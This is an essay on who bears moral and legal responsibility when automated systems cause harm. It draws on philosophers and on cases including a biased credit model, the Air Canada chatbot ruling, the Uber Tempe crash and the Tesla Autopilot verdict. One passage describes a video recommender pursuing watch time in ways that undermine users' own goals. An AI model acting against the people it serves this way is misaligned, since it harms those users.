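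If the bank respects the officer's overrides, she has some control over each refusal, though she still cannot see the pattern. If a second department reverses them, she does not have even weak control over the outcome. As long as she was careful and had no reason to suspect the model, she is not to blame for the harm, but the bank is. The conditions apply to each person separately, so clearing the officer does not clear her managers.

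In the altered case, all of them may be blameless, if running the model was a reasonable risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say there is no gap, because no one deserves blame. A gap theorist could still say there is one, if they meant only that the refusals look like a wrong and that the applicants understandably want someone to blame.

On Kiener's account, the vendor, the bank and the officer would all have to answer to the applicants in either version. His examples of harms that people must guard against include a discriminatory hiring algorithm, and a credit model is not very different. Oddly, if a second department reverses the officer's overrides, she must answer for a refusal she signs, because she contributes to it, but the department need not. It would have acted only if she had decided differently, and Kiener does not think that an unused backup causes the outcome. The department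 may still have to answer for its practice of reversing overrides.

An applicant would do better to start with the bank anyway, because it can compare refusal rates and stop using the model, while the officer can say little more than that she followed the recommendation. Kiener thinks that when nobody was at fault, a short answer can be enough, such as "I did my best, and the failure was beyond my control." That might reassure an applicant that nobody meant to discriminate against him, but it would not tell him why the bank refused him.

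## The view that the machine bears part of the responsibility

In the altered loan case, the vendor, the bank and the officer may all be blameless, yet the refusals still seem morally wrong. The only remaining candidate for blame is the credit model. Few philosophers think any existing system deserves blame, but several argue that a future one could, and their strongest argument starts from how people already treat companies.

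### The parallel with companies

After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company. Yet nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the deaths. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that the law fell short because it looked for guilty individuals and overlooked the company. The law could have held the company responsible and penalised it through its assets or its permission to operate.

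This makes sense only if a company can act. List counts something as an agent if it has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and can act on them together. Economists explain firms' behavior by what the firms want and expect, and List takes the success of these explanations as a provisional reason to think that a firm is an agent distinct from its staff. The same reasoning applies to a driverless car or an automated trading system. He suggests that companies are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

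One objection is that people must be responsible for whatever the machine does, because they build and run it. List replies that parents also help to make their children who they are, yet nobody normally blames them for what their children do as adults. People who knowingly design, authorise or operate a machine do bear some responsibility for its acts, though perhaps less in total than one person would bear for the same act.

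List accepts that a machine does not become responsible for harm just because no person is, any more than a hurricane does. He sets three conditions for responsibility. An agent must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and act on that judgement. It must have the information it needs to do so, or reasonable access to it, and it must control which option it takes.

A well-organised company can meet these conditions. Ethics committees and compliance departments let it judge its own plans, and outsiders can challenge it with moral arguments and get moral arguments in reply. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such an agent "conversable". List sees no reason in principle why a machine could not be conversable too, although he thought in 2021 that existing systems did not meet his conditions.

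Chatbots now look much closer to it. A chatbot asked why it recommended refusing a loan will give reasons, and it may well withdraw them if the user objects. But those reasons may have had nothing to do with the recommendation. A company's press office can also invent reasons, but an investigator can read the company's minutes and question its directors. List mentions a proposal for an "ethical black box", which would log a machine's internal states, much like a flight recorder. With a neural network, an investigator might have a log of every calculation and still be unsure whether ethnicity had counted against the applicant.

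### Moral agency without consciousness

Many philosophers object that only a conscious being can be responsible. In 2004, Floridi and Sanders proposed a less demanding standard for moral agency. Courtenage (2023) describes their account in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*. On this account, a machine can be a moral agent without being conscious if it interacts with its surroundings, operates independently and can change its own rules. They consider such a machine free enough because it could have acted differently.

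But Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility. They think a machine can be the source of a morally wrong act but not a fit target for blame, because it lacks the psychology that blame requires. Their account therefore gives only limited support for blaming the credit model.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, similarly separates acting wrongly from being responsible. To act wrongly, an agent must act intentionally and have some moral concepts. To be responsible, it must also respond to moral reasons and understand them. Semler's example is Lennie in Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, who has a cognitive impairment and kills animals, and eventually a person, without meaning to. Lennie partly knows that he has done something wrong, but he is not responsible for it.

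Semler argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, so a machine could in principle have it. On Semler's account, existing systems, including large language models, fall short because they have no mental states, so they cannot act intentionally, and because they have only minimal moral competence.

This complicates the comparison that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks drew between machines and young children. Semler holds that a child who punches a classmate has done something wrong, even if she is too young to be responsible. If a machine could act wrongly in this way, there might be a wrong that nobody is to blame for, which would be much closer than an accident to what gap theorists have in mind.

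Courtenage thinks machines are not responsible, but he rejects lack of consciousness as the reason. Consciousness is not enough for responsibility, since small children are conscious but not responsible. He also thinks it is unnecessary, since people boycott a company that dumps sewage in a river even though they know the company feels nothing.

The boycott example is less convincing. The philosopher Stephanie Collins holds that a company can be responsible only because it has human members who can be aware of its wrongdoing. If she is right, the comparison with companies fails, because a machine has no members. In reply to a similar worry, List argues that responsibility depends on whether a company responds to moral reasons, not on how it does so.

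### What existing machines lack

If existing systems do not meet the conditions for responsibility, anyone who blames one is mistaking it for an agent. The missing capacities are easiest to see in the loan case.

Engineers could train the credit model to refuse applicants from each ethnic group at the same rate. It would then treat applicants more evenly without understanding why discrimination wrongs them. List describes two ways engineers could build moral judgement into a machine. They can program explicit rules, which are easier to check but very hard to write. Or they can train the machine on thousands of examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgement better but makes the machine's reliability harder to verify. Either way, good behaviour in familiar situations would not show that the machine understood the reasons for it.

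Answering for one's conduct takes more than explaining it. The words of Kiener's lorry driver matter to the child's parents partly because he finds them hard to say, whereas a chatbot can apologise to anyone who asks, even for things it never did.

Blame also has to affect whoever receives it. Sparrow argued that nobody can punish a machine, and Courtenage replies that we punish companies, which cannot suffer either. But a fine works on a company because its directors and shareholders mind losing the money. Erskine (2024) points out in *AI and the future of IR*, an article on international relations, that sanctions against a state can likewise hurt its citizens. A credit model contains no people whom a penalty could affect.

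Engineers can retrain the model after it does harm, and this may well change its behavior, but retraining is closer to repair than to punishment. Blaming the model would not give other vendors a reason to test theirs, and might even encourage them to skip testing.

### Design and manipulation

Suppose someone secretly implants a desire in a man to harm his neighbour, so thoroughly that he cannot conceive of doing anything else. He may choose between stealing from the neighbour and spreading lies about him, and feel entirely free. Courtenage thinks the man is not responsible, because the desire behind the choice is not his own.

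Courtenage argues that a machine is always in this position. Its designers supply its goals and the standards it uses to choose how to pursue them. A company's founders do the same, but its members bring values from outside and can rewrite its policies. Adding an element of chance does not free the machine, because the designers decided to use chance. Letting it rewrite its own code does not free it either, because it would evaluate each change by standards that came from the original design.

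But people do not choose their genes or their upbringing, and we still hold most adults responsible. Courtenage concedes that a loose enough design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible too, though he does not know how loose it would have to be. He imagines a robot that is given only the general goal of making people happy and has to learn how from happy people.

Today's learning systems are hard to place on either side of that line. Their makers don't write a neural network's preferences into it one by one, so they have less control over it than the manipulator has over the man. Tighter control would give the machine a better excuse and leave its makers with a worse one. Loosening the design would weaken the machine's excuse, but it would not give the machine any understanding of right and wrong.

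Erskine sets a standard that a machine might more easily meet, which is reflexive autonomy. A machine with reflexive autonomy could evaluate the instructions it was built with and change them for reasons of its own. Organisations do something like this when they review a failure and revise their procedures. The Phalanx, a naval weapon system that can find, track and fire at targets without human intervention, has only what Erskine calls reactive autonomy. She holds that present machines lack reflexive autonomy and are therefore the tools of the people and states that use them. She takes no position on whether machines could ever have it.

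Some software can revise its own plans, but this may fall well short of what Erskine means by reflexive autonomy. If the bank's model changed one of its own rules to lose fewer profitable customers, it would still be serving the bank's goal. It would come nearer to reflexive autonomy if it concluded that the bank's idea of a good customer was unfair and started lending to people the bank did not want. The bank would probably treat that as a malfunction and switch the model off, so there may be little commercial demand for machines that could be responsible.

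### Who counts as an agent

*Agents without Agency*, by Timaite and Castelle, rejects the assumption behind all these arguments that a system either has agency or lacks it. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is relational, meaning that something becomes an agent when people treat it as one. The same chatbot can therefore be an agent to one user, or in one setting, and a piece of software in another. On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI models are acquiring "more agency", as if it were a quantity that engineers could measure.

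Timaite and Castelle warn that companies have a motive to persuade the public that models are agents, since people who believe this may blame the model and overlook its makers. The motive is plausible, but showing that companies act on it would require evidence of a company making that claim.

The relational account also makes it harder to call machine agency a delusion. If something is an agent because people treat it as one, then someone who treats a chatbot as an agent is not making a factual mistake. Timaite and Castelle can still object that treating chatbots this way lets the wrong people escape blame. But that is an objection to how a society assigns blame, and List could answer it by requiring someone to back the machine with money or insurance.

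Refusing to see any agency in a system can also be dangerous. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, describes a video recommender trained to maximise viewing time. It has no body and does nothing until someone opens the site, so users may not notice that it pursues a goal very effectively, sometimes in ways that undermine their own goals. Someone who meant to go to bed at ten might be more careful if it were obvious that the system was working against that plan.

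### Accountability within a fiction

Perhaps people could treat a machine as an agent without believing that it is one. Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, compares this to a game in which children jump from cushion to cushion, pretending that the living-room floor is lava. He thinks developers should similarly present an AI agent openly as a fictional character. Within the fiction, the agent can be accountable for what it does, even though it is not really a moral agent.

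Fisher applies this to psychiatry. A psychiatrist and a patient both defer to an AI system as if it were an oracle, and the patient ends up with the wrong drug. Nobody seems responsible, because the psychiatrist did not make the decision and the AI cannot answer for it. Fisher argues that if everyone had understood the AI to be a fictional provider of care, they would have been less inclined to defer to it, and the psychiatrist and the healthcare system would have taken responsibility for its advice.

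The fiction contributes very little to that result. The psychiatrist and the healthcare system fill the gap by accepting responsibility, which they could do while describing the AI as software. Accountability within the fiction would not compensate the patient.

The proposal also depends on users remembering that the agent is fictional. Fisher acknowledges that many people think of chatbots as real and sometimes become attached to them. He discusses "grief bots", which imitate someone who has died, and suggests that people too grief-stricken to keep the fiction in mind should probably not use them. Even people who know that a machine is not alive can respond to it as if it were. Erskine recounts a test of a mine-clearing robot, built like a stick insect, that lost a leg each time it set off a mine. When the robot was dragging itself along on its last leg, the colonel in charge stopped the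 test because he thought it was inhumane.

One anecdote does not show how most people would behave, and Fisher offers a theoretical sketch with no experiment. But his fiction is harder to sustain than most, because he wants users to believe what the agent tells them while treating the agent itself as fictional. A company might use that label against users by arguing that no sensible customer would take a fictional character's word about the price of a ticket.

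### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the lower fare after travelling if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel.

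Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for a refund within a week. The airline refused to pay. A representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had linked to the correct page.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

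The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. The tribunal said customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

This is weaker evidence for Timaite and Castelle's warning than it seems. The phrase "separate legal entity" comes from the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's argument. The argument itself grouped the chatbot with human staff and did not depend on the chatbot having any special independence. It would equally have excused the airline for a clerk who gave the wrong advice by phone.

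The decision also has limited legal weight. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, describes it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal had no occasion to consider whether a more sophisticated system should change the result. Because it found the airline careless, it also did not have to decide who should pay when a thoroughly tested chatbot still gets the rules wrong.

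### Systems that act on their own

The chatbot only answered questions, whereas Fisher describes AI agents as systems that can take on a task and complete it without further help. If an airline used an agent to read refund claims overnight, decide them and send out the money, calling that system part of a website would be odd. By List's definition, it would be more clearly an agent than the chatbot was, and the airline's staff would have less chance to catch a mistake before it reached a customer.

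None of this would make the refund agent better able to answer for what it did. Crook treats autonomy and reflexivity as separate dimensions of agency. He uses "autonomy" to mean starting actions without outside prompting, while reflexivity means reflecting on one's own goals and reasons. He rates the video recommender low to moderate on autonomy and very low on reflexivity. The refund agent might rate higher on autonomy but no higher on reflexivity. If it rejected every bereaved passenger's claim overnight, it would have acted alone without understanding that it was treating anyone badly.

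Greater independence may give the people around a system a better excuse, but the machine does not necessarily take on the responsibility they lose. The airline also chose to let the agent pay claims without a human check, and it could have limited the sums or kept someone on duty.

Treating the agent as more like a person might not help the airline legally either. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do in the course of their work, and a referee of List's paper suggested that companies could be liable for their AI agents in much the same way. An airline might prefer to compare its agent to an independent contractor, since clients are often not liable for a contractor's mistakes. But a passenger can sue a contractor, who may have savings or insurance.

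A law could give machines money of their own. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The robots could then be liable without understanding anything or deserving any blame. Someone would still have to provide the money, and for the refund agent that would probably be the airline.

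## The view that responsibility requires control the operator can use

Giving machines their own money would compensate some victims, but after a disaster people usually want a human to answer for it. The easiest one to find is whoever was at the controls. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this person may have had very little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash and protects the people inside. Similarly, the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when the system fails, which protects the system's reputation. Elish calls such an operator a moral crumple zone.

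### The nearest human

In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. They had no gauge that directly showed the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, so they had to infer it from a second tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "Primarily on Human Error" in a front-page headline.

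Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She criticizes the coverage for focusing mostly on them and paying little attention to the people who had designed the control room and put off the repairs.

Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected its own readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the stall warning came back.

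Aviation rules made it easy to blame the pilots. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then can't cope, the only failure under the rules is the pilot's. Yet long stretches of monitoring leave people less alert and less practised, so they are poorly prepared to take over in an emergency.

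Two famous accidents are too few to show how often operators are unfairly blamed, and Elish herself gives a counterexample. When the Therac-25 overdosed patients, newspapers blamed the computer. She points out that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and that months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents.

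The Air France pilots' control stick and the loan officer's override button are both formal powers to intervene. A person can use such a power only if she can tell when to intervene, has the time and skill to do it, and can change the outcome. The officer can't tell from her screen which refusals are wrong, and if a second department reverses her overrides, she can't change the outcome either.

An officer who believes the button gives her control is under a delusion of agency. Other people can make the same mistake about her. An auditor who finds the button on her screen may conclude that she could have stopped the discrimination, and blame her for not trying.

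### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and governments have wanted weapons to stay under "meaningful human control" for more than a decade, but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that human presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful control, which they call tracking and tracing.

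A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that seemed very good at telling wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs it was trained on had snow in the background, and it was detecting the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking depends on what a system would do if the facts were different, so a good record on familiar cases does not establish it.

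Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this person to someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She cannot blame the coin for the outcome because she knows the method is random.

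Both conditions yield questions that someone could ask about the loan system:

- Would the recommendation change if the applicant's income or debts changed?
- Would it stay the same if only the applicant's ethnicity were different, along with whatever in the file correlates with ethnicity but has no bearing on repayment?
- Would it still make sense in unusual circumstances, such as a town where most people have just moved back after a flood?
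- Can anyone at the vendor or the bank say where the model goes wrong, and whom its mistakes would hurt?
- Does that same person accept that refused applicants may hold them responsible?
- Can that person do anything about it?

The first three questions test tracking, and the bank's model fails the second. The last three test tracing. A bank can fail these when the people who understand the model are not the people who accept responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. They count this as a responsibility gap, since neither the programmers nor the commander both understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use. At the bank, the vendor's engineers may know that the model learned from biased old decisions,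 while the manager who would answer for it believes the engineers removed the bias.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. If the bank's managers wanted to turn away one ethnic group and chose the model because it did so, the model would be responding to their reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. In their example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war, and they hold that the attack is under meaningful human control and the commander is culpable. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to clarify whether the condition refers to the reasons that actually move people or the reasons they ought to act on, and prefers the latter. On his reading, the discriminatory model would fail the condition whatever the managers wanted. His version is closer to what a regulator would want to know, but the original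 is more useful for finding out whom to blame.

Someone other than the operator can satisfy the tracing condition. A senior manager could understand the credit model and accept responsibility for it, while the officer signs refusals she can neither assess nor prevent. The system might then be under meaningful human control, but the officer could still become a moral crumple zone. So an organisation that wants to treat its operators fairly also has to ask whether the person it intends to hold responsible has control she can use.

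### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only soften an impact, so the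 system relied on Vasquez to act. Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A second was too little time to do much, but Vasquez had longer than that. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found that neither inexperience nor ignorance of the system played a part. Vasquez had control she could use until she stopped watching the road, so the term "moral crumple zone" fits her less well than it fits the Air France pilots.

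But Uber had made Vasquez's job harder. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and had stopped putting a second operator in its test cars. Its cameras would have shown operators looking away, but it rarely checked the footage. The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. It described such long distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation, which Uber should have planned for.

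Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber in 2019. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The board's finding of probable cause does not settle whether this was fair, because the board's job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Vasquez was at fault, but so were the people at Uber who assigned one person to monitor a machine that seldom seemed to require intervention.

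The car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to a person in the road, which is about as strong a reason to slow down as a driver ever has. It is less clear whether it failed the tracing condition. Vasquez knew that the system was experimental and that she was supposed to supervise it. Uber's managers had the footage, so they were in a position to know that people in her role stop paying attention. If being in a position to understand is enough, the crash traces to both Vasquez and the managers. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that tracing should ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and nobody was preventing it that evening.

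After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. These changes made it easier for operators to use their control and made the car depend less on it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

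The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out facts that both sides mostly accepted. McGee had pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave him no warning. He would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up.

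According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere, including on this two-lane country road. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla had the records but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

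Tesla argued that McGee was to blame, and it had some good evidence. McGee testified that he knew it was his job to drive safely and react to stop signs. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers have at the same junction. But according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the court held that a jury could reasonably find Autopilot defective, so the case went to trial.

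In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Singleton Schreiber, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, puts the full compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share was about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so Tesla owed about $243 million despite its smaller share of the fault.

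The shares of fault would have mattered much more if McGee had been the victim, as the driver is in most fatal Autopilot crashes. Marquette University Law School points out that under the rules in most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing. The driver would then have borne the whole loss, even though the jury thought the manufacturer was partly to blame.

In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, is still pending. Tesla wants the verdict thrown out, blaming the driver's recklessness and denying that any defect caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied in September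 2026 that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's defects contributed to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

The tracking condition gives a mixed result. The car sped up in response to McGee pressing the accelerator. But McGee also wanted not to hit anyone, and the car detected the obstacles but did not alert him. It also failed to respond to one of Tesla's own reasons, since the company had decided that the steering feature did not belong on such roads but still let drivers use it there.

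The tracing condition explains more. McGee accepted that he was responsible for the car, but he also testified that he thought it would stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla knew far more about the car's limits and had a record of McGee's inattention, but maintained that he was responsible. This is much like the case of the programmers and the commander, where one side had the knowledge and the other accepted responsibility. The match is imperfect because McGee also said he understood that the car could not stop in all circumstances, and Tesla was certainly in a position to understand that people would hold it responsible, even though it refused to accept a role it may have had.

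In the last five seconds, McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash, as the plaintiffs' own expert said. Tesla had its best opportunities in the preceding three months. If the jury had considered only the final seconds, it would have had little reason to blame anyone but McGee.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so this requirement would apply to the loan model. It leaves cars largely to separate vehicle rules.

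Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of "automation bias", which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

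If a second department routinely reinstated refusals by the model that the officer had overturned, the bank would have trouble showing that the officer had the authority to overrule the model. Even an officer with full authority would see only one file at a time, so someone else would have to monitor the refusals as a group.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's provision on automation bias concentrates on developers and does too little about the design and working conditions that lead people to over-rely on a system. They also question whether the law should only make people aware of the risk when it could regulate the risk directly. The Tempe crash supports their argument, because warning Vasquez about complacency would probably have done less good than putting a second person in the car.

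None of this binds the bank yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 14 will now apply to credit models from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

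### When nobody can know enough

Both the tracing condition and Article 14 require somebody to understand the system, and critics can object that nobody understands an opaque one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly doubt that generals can at present make all the judgments they would need to make before using an autonomous weapon. A general would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can obey the laws of war in that particular place, how easily the enemy could tamper with its software, whether anyone could switch it off in time, and how well its supervisors were trained. Ordering generals to take responsibility would not give them this knowledge.

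Part of the objection is mistaken about what the person has to know. Tracing requires the person to understand what a system can do and what may follow from using it, but not to have an explanation for every output. The bank's statisticians could understand enough if they knew how often their neural network wrongly refuses people and which groups it refuses most.

The objection is much stronger when a system keeps learning, or when people use it for tasks it hasn't been tested on. Past error rates may then be a poor guide to future ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people should restrict such a system to the kinds of operation in which they can control it, and change its surroundings if necessary. For example, a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists might stay under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

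A critic could answer that nobody can draw the boundary without already knowing where the system fails. This is a real difficulty for a weapon used in an unfamiliar city. But an organisation can also restrict a system based on what people can check and undo, which requires less knowledge of how the system works. For instance, it can stop a model from learning between tests, or limit the model to decisions that someone can reverse before they do much harm. These restrictions cost money and reduce speed, and competitors may not adopt them.

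Khomkhunsorn places more weight on psychology. He would use the tracing condition to cultivate a sense of responsibility in the people around a system, so that they do not distance themselves from its results. That might have helped at Uber, where the operator had control but failed to use it. It would do harm at a bank that reverses its officer's overrides, because training her to feel responsible for every refusal would strengthen her delusion of agency and make her a more willing crumple zone.

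The bank would do better to change her job. It could let the model approve loans by itself and send every other application to the officer without the model's score, so that she would have to judge the file on its merits. Her decision would be final, and someone else would compare approval rates between groups each month. The arrangement would not be perfectly fair, because applicants the model did not approve would still wait longer for an answer. But the officer would have a decision she could actually make, so it would be reasonable to hold her responsible for it.

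## The view that responsibility can be accepted or assigned in advance

Giving the loan officer a decision she can actually make would not help in the altered loan case, where the model became biased although everyone took reasonable care. Some philosophers think someone can be responsible even then, because people can take on the duties that normally follow from fault without having been at fault, either by volunteering after the harm or by agreeing beforehand. Legislators do something similar when they decide in advance who will pay for harm.

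### Vicarious responsibility

Vicarious responsibility is responsibility for what someone or something else does. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, explains it with the example of a child at a family dinner who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. People expect the child's parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If the parents only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

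Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame when an autonomous system does harm. But the people who built it may be "morally entangled" with it, because it is unclear where their agency ends and its behaviour begins. Even if a model learns from data, an engineer chose the data, set the goal and decided when the training had succeeded. Engineers are also often best placed to foresee and correct a system's failures. Goetze thinks both facts give them a duty to respond when the system harms someone.

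Suppose a military drone mistakes a child for a threat and kills her. In Goetze's view, the developers, the officers who ordered the drone's use and the politicians who authorised it should all take responsibility. They owe the family an apology, an explanation and, if possible, compensation. The developers might also have to change the system, or even give up their military contracts. They all have these duties whether or not they choose them, and refusing to carry them out may be a further wrong.

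A strong entanglement creates an obligation, while a weak one gives a person only some reason to act. The strength depends on how important the connection is to the person's identity, so parents usually owe more for their children's behaviour than citizens do for their state's. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) applies the idea to machine-learning researchers. It argues that they are strongly entangled with their own earlier scientific selves and must answer for published claims that others cannot replicate.

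Identity seems the wrong measure for engineers, though, because an engineer who writes software only to pay the rent would owe a victim less than a colleague who loves the job. Goetze could avoid this by relying on what engineers can foresee and correct, which does not depend on how they see themselves. But then the duty looks much like an ordinary professional duty. Goetze considers professional codes inadequate because they do not explain why computing professionals should be the ones responsible. They are also hard to enforce, since an engineer expelled from a computing association can keep working, whereas a doctor guilty of malpractice may not.

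### Taking responsibility at will

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that people can make themselves responsible by communicating that they hereby take responsibility, much as a patient's consent permits an operation that would otherwise be an assault. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI creates responsibility gaps, although he has also argued that AI makes too many people responsible.

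The philosophers Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a senior military commander give a "blank check" by accepting in advance blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons did. Kiener objects that blame is appropriate only if someone was at fault. The commander's declaration therefore adds nothing if she was at fault, and it cannot make her blameworthy if she was not, just as people cannot make themselves worthy of hatred by announcing that they are.

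Criminal law includes some strict liability offences, which require no proof of fault. Kiener thinks they are a poor model for war crimes, because most are less serious and carry little stigma. Strict liability also usually falls on the people who benefit most from a dangerous activity, but a commander is fighting for her country. Letting her decide case by case whether to accept liability would be fairer to her, but then she could decline and leave the gap open.

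Kiener thinks people can instead take on answerability, a duty to explain the harm to those entitled to an explanation. This may lead to further duties, such as apologising, following up on the victims' wellbeing and preventing similar harm. People can accept answerability before or after the harm, but only if they were involved in developing or using the system. An apology from a stranger might insult the victims or distract from someone who should apologise.

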